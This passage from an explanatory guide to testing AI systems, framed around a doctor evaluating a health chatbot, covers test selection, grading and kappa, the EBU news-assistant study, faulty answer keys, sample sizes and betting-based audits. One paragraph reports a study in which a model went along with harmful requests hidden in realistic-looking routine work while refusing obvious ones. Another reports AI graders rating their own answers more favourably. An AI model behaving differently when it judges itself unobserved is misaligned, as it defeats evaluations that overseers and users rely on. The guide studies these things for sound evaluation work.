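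In November 2026, Asgari and colleagues compared 14 ways of choosing tasks from existing AI agent benchmarks without first running the agent, measuring how many failures each method found per test. One benchmark had 500 software problems and existing results for 13 agents. The most productive method used a separate language model to score each problem's difficulty on five criteria, such as how hard the fault would be to locate. The 100 problems rated most difficult produced a median of 53.0 failures per agent, compared with 27.4 for 100 problems chosen at random.

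The same hard problems gave poor estimates of the agents' overall success rates, with a median error of 25.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for randomly chosen problems. Sorting the problems into categories and taking one from each in turn reduced the error to 1.8 points but found just 29 failures. Choosing by difficulty also helps less when agents fail most tasks. On a benchmark where the typical agent failed more than three-quarters of the tasks, nine hard tasks produced a median of eight failures and nine random ones produced seven.

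None of the ten benchmarks was devoted to medical or legal advice, so the size of the gain may be different for a health chatbot. The aims of finding failures and measuring how often they occur will probably still conflict, so the doctor should keep the cases for each aim separate and label each set before running it.

### AI systems that write or choose the cases

Language models now write many of the test cases. In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, the model inside the testing tool wrote 80% of the test cases that exposed failures in a text-labelling program, and 64% of those that did so in a question-answering bot. People still chose what to ask the model for and decided whether an answer was wrong.

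An AI agent can also take over choosing the next test. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) tried this on a system that detects other aircraft from camera images. The agent chose from 1,440 combinations of time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather. Other software made a scene to match each choice, and the agent learned whether the detector had failed before choosing again. This is adaptive testing, in which earlier results guide each new choice. A statistical model estimated which combinations were likely to make the detector fail, and its estimates sometimes overrode the agent's choice.

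The researchers also planted failures in a program that recognised coloured digits and tried the agent on it. The agent did much better when the program had never seen a certain digit or colour in training than when ten unrelated combinations of digit and colour were missing. So an agent of this kind may be good at following a pattern but still miss an isolated failure. It also can't look outside the categories it receives, so if the experts leave out flocks of birds, the agent won't test them. Martin and colleagues propose, as future work, removing the need for an expert to define these categories.

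Experts also have to start the search in a new field. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) calls this the "cold-start", when there is no data or template to build on and people from the field have to write the first cases. Experts then have to reject bad suggestions from the model that generates more cases. For example, AdaTest's language model proposed "I am tired of being silenced" as a sentence that a program should not label negative, though most people would call it negative. Such mistakes may be harder to see in medicine, where perhaps only a clinician would notice that a fictional patient's symptoms don't fit together.

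AI can help with this checking too. *SafeMed-R1* describes a set of questions that the language model DeepSeek-R1 answered up to five times each. The 6.4% that it failed all five times went to an expert panel, where at least two licensed clinicians reviewed each one. The panel removed or rewrote any question on which the experts couldn't agree. This is a sensible use of experts' time, since repeated failure can mean that the question is bad. But it won't catch a question if its writer and the model agree on a wrong answer.

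### Why the search still misses failures

Experts test what they think of, which depends partly on chance. One of the technology workers tried simple sums on the bot because a child's maths textbook was lying nearby. In the CheckList experiment, people who worked unaided covered about three language skills on average, compared with seven or eight for those who had the list. Even a thorough list has gaps, and AdaTest users found many failures in topics where CheckList's own tests had recorded failure rates of 0% and 4%. Instructions can also narrow the search, so *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues from a review of 228 testing exercises that assessors should publish the instructions they give.

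Cases written by experts are also usually tidier than real messages. A doctor tends to give the age, the symptoms and when they started, in that order, while a patient may write "feel awful, is it the prawns". Conversations written by AI have a similar problem. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed four leading models pairs of transcripts, one from an AI-written test and one from real use. The models judged the test more realistic in only 1% to 14% of pairs, depending on the model.

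The researchers then had the AI tester draft several versions of each message and revise them using criticism from the model under test. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 10% to 26%. In the more realistic tests, Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, though it had refused when the harm was obvious, while GPT-5.5 showed less worrying behaviour than before. Tidy cases can therefore make a system look either better or worse than it is. The doctor can reduce the problem cheaply by asking former patients to retell the vignettes in their own words and leaving their spelling uncorrected.

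Published cases can also end up in later models' training data, and a developer may deliberately train on them to fix the faults. That may help users, but as Ribeiro and Lundberg point out, it spoils those cases as a test. The usual compromise is to publish some cases, so that readers can judge their quality, and keep the rest private for a retest. With black-box access, even the private cases pass through the company's servers, and the company may keep them. The doctor should check the account's data settings before starting and expect to write some new cases for each retest.

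## Grading the answers, and what to do when graders are wrong

Suppose the chatbot has answered 200 of the doctor's test cases. Someone has to decide which answers are wrong, and competent people will disagree. If the chatbot tells the woman with the aching jaw to see a doctor today, one cardiologist may fail the answer because she needs an ambulance, while another may pass it because it at least gets her examined.

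### Reference answers and rubrics

Before they see any output, the experts should settle that question by agreeing on a reference answer, which is the answer or range of answers that will count as right. For this woman it might be "call an ambulance or go to an emergency department now". Experts who write it after reading a fluent, sympathetic reply may persuade themselves to accept "today". If the facts can change, as voting deadlines do, the reference answer also needs a date.

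A rubric is the set of written rules a grader applies. The doctor's rubric might fail any answer that doesn't tell the woman to get emergency care now, whatever else it gets right, and record separately whether the chatbot explained why. A rubric should include borderline examples, since those cause most of the arguments.

Longer rubrics cover more but can give too little weight to what matters most. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases its own list of 30 yes-or-no criteria, after a pilot in which shorter lists missed core content and longer ones spread the marks over minor details. Physicians then answered 285 of the cases and other physicians graded the answers, which met only 34% of the criteria on average.

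Practising doctors probably miss two-thirds of the criteria because they answer briefly and the lists reward answers that mention everything, not because they overlook that much of what matters. All 30 criteria count equally, so leaving out a safety warning lowers the score no more than leaving out a minor detail. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

How the marks are added up also affects the score. Because the physicians had met about ten criteria per case, the team also calculated a score that gives no credit for the first nine criteria an answer meets. The 11 AI models tested met 40% to 52% of the criteria, but the same answers scored 18% to 33% by this second method.

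### Blinding and independent grading

Graders shouldn't know who or what wrote an answer, because they may go easy on a product they like or be harder on a machine than on a person. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 AI models with 60 practitioners on 60 real outpatient cases. All the reports followed the same format, so the layout revealed less about who or what wrote them. The team removed the names, shuffled the reports and gave them to five senior practitioners to score.

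The best model, DeepSeek-R1, outscored the practitioners in 58 of the 60 cases. The grading was blind, so the graders were unlikely to be deferring to a famous model, though they may still have recognised a machine's style. The scores measure only senior practitioners' approval of the reports, and nobody tested whether patients would have recovered. The team reviewed the models' reports for safety and found invented content and boilerplate.

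At least two people should grade each answer without seeing each other's grades, and the assessor needs a written rule for settling disagreements. A German study from July 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues), shows how this works on a large scale. Five AI models each answered 3,800 questions from medical students' revision flashcards. Physicians marked every answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

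All ten physicians graded the answers to 200 of the questions. Two physicians graded each of the rest, and if they produced no majority on at least one of a question's five answers, another physician graded all five. The first two produced no majority on 2,770 of 18,000 answers (15%), and the extra physician settled 2,537 of these. The extra votes also created 120 new ties, which can happen when one of the first two has abstained. The team left out the 2% of answers that still had no agreed grade. Leaving out so few is reasonable, but disputed answers are probably harder than average, so an assessor who drops them should publish how many were dropped.

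### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two graders who pass almost everything will often agree by luck. Suppose graders A and B each pass 80% of the chatbot's 200 answers:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 145 | 15 |
| **A fails** | 15 | 25 |

They agree on 170 answers, or 85%. If each had passed a random 80%, both would have passed 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both would have failed 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. So chance alone would produce 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining gap the graders closed:

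κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The German physicians agreed with each other on 84.1% of answers on average, and their mean kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. They graded answers to short factual questions and could see a reference answer, so graders of longer advice to patients would probably agree less. They agreed little on how difficult the questions were, scoring 0.21 on a related measure.

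Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers deserve the same grade. The physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was usually wrong, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was slightly lower for the small model (0.62 compared with 0.66), because graders who fail most answers agree more often by chance. An assessor should therefore publish the table of counts with the kappa.

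### What disagreement does to the results

In the table above, both graders failed 25 answers (12.5%), and at least one failed 55 (27.5%). The rule for settling disputes can more than double the failure rate, so the assessor has to choose it before seeing the grades. For a test of emergency advice, there's a good case for failing any answer that either expert considers dangerous.

Graders who agree can also both be wrong. Suppose they catch 90% of the bad answers but also fail 10% of the good ones. If the chatbot's real failure rate is 5%, the measured rate will be

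0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%,

nearly three times too high. If the real rate is 50%, the two kinds of mistake cancel out and the measured rate is also 50%. Grading mistakes therefore do the most damage when failures are rare, as they should be in a product that people rely on. Running more test cases doesn't help, because a bigger test only measures the wrong figure more precisely.

Grading errors affect rankings less than they affect measured failure rates. With the same graders, a second chatbot that actually fails 10% of the time would have a measured failure rate of 18%. It would still rank below the first, although the gap would shrink from five points to four. But if a strict grader marks one chatbot and a lenient grader marks the other, the order can easily reverse, so each grader should get a random mix of answers from every system. Even then, small gaps mean little. The two weakest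 models in the German study got 19.2% and 17.8% of answers right, which is too close to rank when physicians disagree on about one answer in six.

### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

In February 2025 the BBC published a test of how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. The German broadcaster DW reported that more than half of the answers had significant problems, and that almost a fifth of those that cited the BBC introduced factual errors. The BBC then repeated the test on a much larger scale with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

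For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The organisers drew the questions from what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and didn't choose them for difficulty. Each prompt included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

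In total, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions, plus 353 answers to local questions that some broadcasters had added. They didn't see which assistant had written each answer. They looked for five kinds of problem:

- inaccurate facts or quotes
- claims that the cited sources didn't support
- opinions presented as facts
- editorialising, meaning that the assistant added a view its source didn't contain
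- too little context for a non-expert to understand the answer

For each kind, the journalist recorded no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". A significant inaccuracy was one that could materially mislead the reader. The journalists received written and video briefings with examples, and judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

Some errors were easy to grade, such as when Copilot named Francis as the current pope and said in the same answer that he had died in April. Others depended on the grader's judgment. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", but its source suggested that he lacked "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE considered this an important difference, though another newsroom might have accepted the wording.

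Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. The results for the four assistants depended heavily on the criterion:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, excluding quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini came last by a wide margin because of its sourcing, yet it had the fewest significant factual errors. The study counted any answer without a link to a specific source as having a significant sourcing issue, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link.

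The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), puts the share of misrepresented news at 45%. This is misleading because the figure includes correct answers without links. A missing link is a real fault, since readers can't check the answer, but it doesn't misrepresent the news. The 20% of answers with significant inaccuracies in facts or quotes is probably closer to what most people would understand by the headline. Some sourcing faults also misrepresent the news, such as when Gemini repeatedly credited claims to broadcasters that hadn't made them.

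The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. The answers may partly have differed in quality, because the assistants may have less material to draw on in a language like Georgian than in English. But some journalists may also have been stricter, and since each broadcaster graded only its own answers, the two explanations can't be separated. The BBC, CBC, DW and NPR all worked in English, so they could have graded one shared batch of answers to check whether their journalists were equally strict. The comparison between assistants is more reliable, because every broadcaster graded all four.

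Project teams rechecked every significant issue the journalists reported. This would have removed unfair criticisms, but the EBU describes no similar recheck of the answers that journalists had passed. It also gives no kappa or other figure for how often two journalists agreed. The graders' employers have a stake in the result, since AI assistants compete with them for audiences and the EBU used the findings to call for tougher regulation. Hiding the assistants' names doesn't remove that stake. The report's many examples at least let readers judge the grading for themselves.

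The BBC's own figures suggest that the assistants improved between the two rounds, as the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. This is only a rough comparison, because the second round used different questions, probably with fewer on fast-moving stories, and the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants.

The broadcasters also published the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which defines 38 kinds of error, most with real examples. It distinguishes between invented quotes, altered quotes, and real quotes credited to the wrong person. Anyone writing a rubric for news answers could start from this list.

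The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cited the 45% figure, which was a year old by then and is weak evidence about the models people use now.

### When the answer key is wrong

Experts make mistakes in reference answers too, and a strong AI system can expose them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, solved 49 of them.

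The team at first marked Astra wrong on several more problems. When they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer to each of these problems was right once the experts had corrected the errors.

To simplify grading, Chandra and colleagues gave each model specific values and asked for a number instead of a formula. Physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, and using an AI grader to compare them would have introduced another source of error. A check after the final runs still found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, and the team accepted the alternative conventions the models had chosen.

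Faulty answer keys are common in older physics tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 308 apparent model errors on six well-known benchmarks. They attributed 194 to wrong reference answers or unclear questions, 95 to faulty grading and only 19 to the model. One grading program gave no marks for *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as the equivalent √6*P*/18. One question didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the resulting answers differ by a factor of four.

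OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, and 79% after corrections. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because Ansari and colleagues dropped flawed questions and kept only 116 of 202. They point out that the model had often solved the dropped questions correctly, so the cuts didn't just remove its failures.

For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. This kind of review can find right answers marked wrong, but not wrong answers marked right. That hardly matters when the answers are precise numbers, since a model is unlikely to give the same wrong number as the answer key. It matters a lot for medical advice, because a chatbot and a careless expert could both wrongly settle on "see your doctor this week".

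The doctor should therefore have a fresh expert recheck some passes as well as the failures, without knowing which are which. Any correction to the answer key should apply to every system in the test. Publishing the scores from before and after the corrections lets readers see how much difference they made.

### When checking is easier than doing

An expert can often check work that they couldn't easily have produced. A programmer can check code by running it, and software can verify each step of a formal mathematical proof. The doctor can compare the chatbot's advice with the reference answer in seconds, even if the experts needed an hour to agree on that answer. Forcing the chatbot to choose from a fixed list of answers would make grading even faster, but the format can change the score.

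Omissions are harder to check for, such as when a legal research tool leaves out a decisive case. The facts in a long report can all be right even though it misses the main point, and an answer key won't reveal this.

Chandra and colleagues noticed something similar when physicists asked AI agents to come up with new research problems. The agents dwelt on details that a person might find uninteresting. No answer key can settle whether a problem is interesting, and the team couldn't quantify this impression.

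So a system can correct experts on a well-defined calculation and still disappoint them on work that needs judgement. Experts grading such work have to rely on their own sense of what is good, and may mark down a good alternative because they would have done it differently.

Experts sometimes can't tell whether an answer is right. They need to be allowed to say so, because a forced guess looks like a real grade in the results. Among the German physicians, the median abstention rate rose with difficulty, from 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions to 13.7% of answers to the hardest. When graders can't judge an answer, an assessor can ask the system for something they can check, such as a source or a worked calculation.

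### AI graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so assessors increasingly have a language model do it. Philipp and colleagues gave nine models the same grading rules as their ten physicians. Each physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine averaged a kappa of 0.71. The best AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69 against the majority of all ten, and the weakest, Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.33. A vote among the best combination of five AI graders did no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

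Five of the AI graders had also answered the questions. Four of these rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than graders from other model families did. Most also rated a related model's answers more favourably. A grader that is lenient towards every model would show the same gap, so this doesn't prove favouritism. It's still safer to choose a grader whose developer made none of the systems under test.

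AI graders also rarely report that they can't judge an answer. Seven of the nine abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash never did, even on the questions that physicians found hardest. An assessor who relies on such a grader gets a verdict on almost every answer, with little indication of which ones need an expert.

Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on physicians' grading decisions, then tested it on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 models that were not in its training data. Testing on unseen models was sensible because a grader might learn the quirks of the systems it was trained on. For their main results, they still preferred GPT-5.1, a stricter grader that had not been trained on their physicians' decisions.

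To audit an AI grader, the doctor could let it grade everything and have two physicians independently grade a random sample without seeing its grades. The doctor should count wrong passes and wrong failures separately for each system under test, because overall agreement can be high even when the grader misses many dangerous answers. If 10% of the chatbot's answers are dangerous and the AI grader passes half of those, it can still agree with the physicians 95% of the time. The doctor could also shuffle the order in which the grader sees the answers, and check whether it gives long answers better grades than the physicians do.

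These counts can also be used to correct the measured failure rate. If the AI grader catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, a measured failure rate of 14% implies a real rate of (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%. But at that rate, a random sample of 200 answers would contain only about ten bad ones, far too few to show whether the grader catches 90% of them or 60%.

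## Deciding how many tests to run

One confirmed failure can disprove a claim that the chatbot never fails, but showing that it rarely fails can take thousands of tests, so the price per test soon matters. The number of tests needed is simple to calculate, but the calculation relies on assumptions that are easy to violate.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong answer to a share *p* of the messages that patients with these symptoms send. If the doctor picks one such message at random, the chatbot passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the odds of the next, it passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

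1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 5% failure rate and 20 tests, this comes to 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The doctor would have about a one-in-three chance of missing a fault that affects one patient in twenty. To have a 95% chance of catching it, they need (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is 59 tests. Rarer failures need many more:

| Failure rate | Tests for a 50% chance of seeing a failure | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
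|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The same formula applies to tests of people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question AI companies' staff about work that AI did for them, to check that somebody understands it. If staff would fail a quarter of these audits, choosing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. For lower failure rates, the paper suggests looking for warning signs instead of relying on random selection.

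It takes fewer tests to see a failure than to measure how often failures occur. The doctor would need about 480 random tests to measure a failure rate of around 5% to within two percentage points, according to a standard formula that Wiesbrock gives. Comparing two versions of a system takes even more tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an assessor needs about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has halved a 1% failure rate.

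### When every test passes

Suppose the chatbot passes all *n* tests. The doctor can then work out which failure rates would make such a clean result unlikely. The highest rate that would still produce one 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. After 200 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/200, or 1.5%.

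Medicine has used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to fellow surgeons when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They advised using it for more than 30 patients. With fewer, it sets the upper bound slightly too high. For 20 clean tests it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%.

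The bound is a worst case, and the real rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule can make a side effect that never appeared in trials look more common than it is. The rule also applies to subgroups, with *n* as the size of the subgroup. If only 30 of the doctor's 200 messages came from women over 70, the bound for those women is about 10%.

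A single failure in the 200 tests would raise the upper bound on the overall failure rate from 1.5% to about 2.4%. Poor grading raises the bound too, because the calculation includes only the failures that graders catch. If graders find no failures but would miss half of all dangerous answers, the bound doubles from 1.5% to 3%.

A clean test result is weaker evidence against rare failures than against common ones. Kaur calculates the difference for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gave harmful answers 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of answering all 520 without a harmful answer. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 59%, so a clean result is little evidence against that rate. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, even 100,000 tests would find no failures 37% of the time. Kaur argues that in such cases developers should rely on other kinds of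 evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

### Do the tests resemble real use?

These figures describe the messages from which the doctor drew the tests. If patients send different messages, the 1.5% bound may not apply, however many tests the doctor ran. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. This difference may be appropriate, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. But Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks, so it is hard to check how well the benchmarks imitate them.

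A system can also have an acceptable average failure rate but fail too often for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a railway system that is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses two in 100 million people with dark skin and almost nobody with light skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, but the system misses people with dark skin twice as often as allowed. A doctor who wants to rule out a 1% failure rate for men and for women separately therefore needs about 299 tests without a failure for each group.

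### Why variants add less than new cases

The doctor might get 960 answers with little extra work by writing 60 stories and producing 16 versions of each, with different ages, sexes and wordings. But those answers wouldn't be independent. If the chatbot mistakes one woman's heart attack for a stomach bug, it will probably make the same mistake when she is five years older.

Survey statisticians have a correction for this. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits it to Kish, who in 1965 studied surveys that sample people in clusters. Suppose a case has *m* variants, each result has variance *v*, and any two results have correlation *r*. The variance of their total is

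*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv* = *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

If the results were independent, it would be just *mv*. The factor in brackets, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, is the design effect. The number of answers divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent answers that would give the same information.

If *r* is 0.5, the design effect for 16 variants is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, and the 960 answers are equivalent to about 960 / 8.5 ≈ 113 independent ones. With all 960 correct, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate if the answers were independent, but a more realistic figure is around 3/113, or 2.7%. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in such formulas is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

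Extra variants soon add little. With the same correlation, four variants of each story would give as much information as 96 independent answers, and an unlimited number would give only as much as 120. The doctor would learn more by writing another 60 stories. A large number of answers can come from very few separate cases. For example, one headline failure rate for a health chatbot on emergencies is based on four vignettes.

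The correlation varies a lot in practice:

- *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation was 0.171, so they were worth about 1,716 independent responses, and the published margins of error should have been about 2.3 times as wide. The main findings survived a reanalysis that allowed for this.
- *Who Gets Named* (2026) used 120 prompts and collected 20 answers to each. With a correlation of 0.258, its 2,400 answers were worth 407.
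- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests advice on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions built from each underlying rule. The correlation was around 0.9, so the whole benchmark was worth only about 130 independent questions. Once the analysis treated each rule as one observation, none of the four closest pairs of top models differed significantly.

Clustering is less of a problem when comparing systems. If two chatbots answer the same stories, the doctor can compare them story by story, and differences in difficulty between stories largely cancel out. *Who Gets Named* compares models this way and doesn't apply the design effect to those comparisons.

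Repeated runs of one prompt also form a cluster, so a report has to make clear whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites an example from the documentation for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found four prompts on which the model did worse than a fixed refusal. This supports a failure rate of between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts. The count doesn't show what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which matters more to users.

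### Why a search for failures can't measure a rate

Adaptive testing can prove that a failure exists but, like any hunt for hard cases, it inflates the measured failure rate.

Suppose the doctor has 1,000 real messages, of which 100 don't mention chest pain. The chatbot fails on 20% of those 100 and on 1% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 2.9%. If the doctor notices the pattern and takes half of the test cases from those 100, the chatbot will fail about 10.5% of the tests, more than three times the real rate.

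The doctor in this example can correct the figure because they know how common each kind of message is. The corrected figure is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate version of this method. Its software picks each case with a known probability, favouring those likely to be informative, then gives less weight to cases that were more likely to be picked. On text-classification tasks, this typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with the same number of random cases. When *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) left out the weighting in similar experiments, the estimates were biased.

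An expert following a hunch can't make this correction. The doctor doesn't know how likely they were to think of an aching jaw, or of a symptom that never crossed their mind. Kaur goes further and counts an entire search as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer. A second trial requires someone else to start from scratch without seeing the first person's notes.

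Ordinary significance tests assume that the assessor fixed the number of tests in advance, or at least chose it without regard to the results. Someone who recalculates after every answer and stops at the first "significant" result will eventually get one, even from a system that meets the standard. Assessors may also stop early for innocent reasons. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) mentions budgets running out and providers withdrawing models.

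### Testing by betting

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) worked out what an assessor can still conclude after choosing the cases and deciding when to stop during testing. They count a group of inputs as a failure mode only if it makes up at least a minimum share of real use (5% in their experiments). The agreed standard is a required accuracy, *q*.

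The method tests two null hypotheses, which are statements that an assessor tries to refute. The model's null hypothesis is that the system has no failure mode, meaning that its accuracy is at least *q* in every group large enough to count. Rejecting this hypothesis means that the system has a failure mode. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's way of choosing cases will find a failure mode by test number *m* at the latest, and that the auditor will then keep testing groups with accuracy below *q*. If this second hypothesis is rejected, the system has passed this particular audit.

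To test the model's null, the auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each test, they choose a group of inputs and bet that the system will do badly on a case from it. The odds are set so that no bet is better than fair if the model's null is true. The auditor's wealth over time is called an e-process. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains that a clever choice of when to quit can't make a fair game favourable. So if the null is true, the auditor's average wealth on quitting is at most one, whatever they do.

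The auditor therefore has at most a 1-in-20 chance of finishing with 20 units, because a higher chance would push the average above one. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the stronger result that the chance of *ever* reaching 20 is also at most 1 in 20. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin, which says that a gambler who starts with one coin and plays until he has won all the casino's money will probably fail. So an auditor who reports a failure mode only when their wealth reaches 20 will wrongly report one in a sound system at most 5% of the time. For an error rate of α, the threshold is 1/α.

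In the simplest version, the auditor bets on one specific alternative. Suppose the required accuracy is 90% and the auditor bets that the true accuracy is 70%. A failure has probability 0.3 under the alternative and 0.1 under the requirement, so each failure multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. Each success multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78. If the true accuracy is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1, which makes the bet fair.

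If the chatbot fails 6 tests out of 20, the auditor's wealth is

3⁶ × (0.7 / 0.9)¹⁴ ≈ 21.6

This is past the threshold of 20, so the auditor can stop and report a failure mode. Five failures in 20 tests would give only 5.6, and the auditor could keep testing. Three failures in the first three tests would also be enough, since 3³ = 27.

This freedom means the doctor needs somewhat more evidence. If the doctor had committed to exactly 20 random tests from one group, five failures would have been enough for an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the 1/α threshold is stricter than necessary when the number of tests is capped.

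The choice of alternative also matters. The auditor will typically need about 20 tests if the group's real accuracy is 70%, and about 160 if it is 80%. At 85%, the bet tends to lose money even though the group is still a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried bets that adjust to the failure rate seen so far. Another variation spreads the stake over many possible starting points, because an auditor may need a while to find a weakness.

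The doctor can switch groups at any time, but within a group they have to draw cases at random from real use. Picking the nastiest message in the group would make the bet unfair. If the doctor writes the cases, a failure mode they find may be rarer in real use than the minimum share. Variants of one story also break the rules, because the results of earlier variants help predict later ones. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* handles related cases by betting on each independent block as a whole, so the doctor could treat a story and all its variants as a single bet.

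### What passing such an audit means

A system can't pass this audit early. Zhou and colleagues prove that before test *m*, no valid method can reject the auditor's null with a probability above the method's error rate, because the auditor might still find a weakness. From test *m*, the auditor starts a second bet that the system will do well.

Suppose *m* is 40, the required accuracy is still 90%, and the second bet is on 98%. Each success then multiplies the wealth by about 1.09, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. The wealth takes 36 successes in a row to exceed 20, so even a system that makes no mistakes needs 75 tests to pass. The paper recommends a larger *m* when failures would be dangerous or when the assessor is looking for rarer failures.

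Passing certifies that the system has no failure mode only if the auditor's choices would eventually settle on groups with accuracy below *q* whenever a failure mode exists. With such an auditor, the two null hypotheses become exact opposites as *m* grows without limit. Some algorithms meet this condition, such as one that keeps sampling at random and learns to predict where the system fails, but a human expert is not guaranteed to meet it. Zhou and colleagues suggest combining the two, since experts can supply knowledge when data are scarce and an algorithm can ensure that the search eventually covers everything. Even then, the guarantee holds in the limit and not after any particular number of tests.

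The researchers tested the method with automated auditors on 448 difficult science questions, using a simulated system that did badly on chemistry. They ran 100 simulated audits for each setting, and the auditor could label up to 250 questions in each audit. Auditors that adapted to earlier results found the weakness far more often than those with a fixed plan. An auditor given the location of the weakness in advance needed only about 15 to 25 questions. When the simulated system had no weakness, none of the methods reported one.

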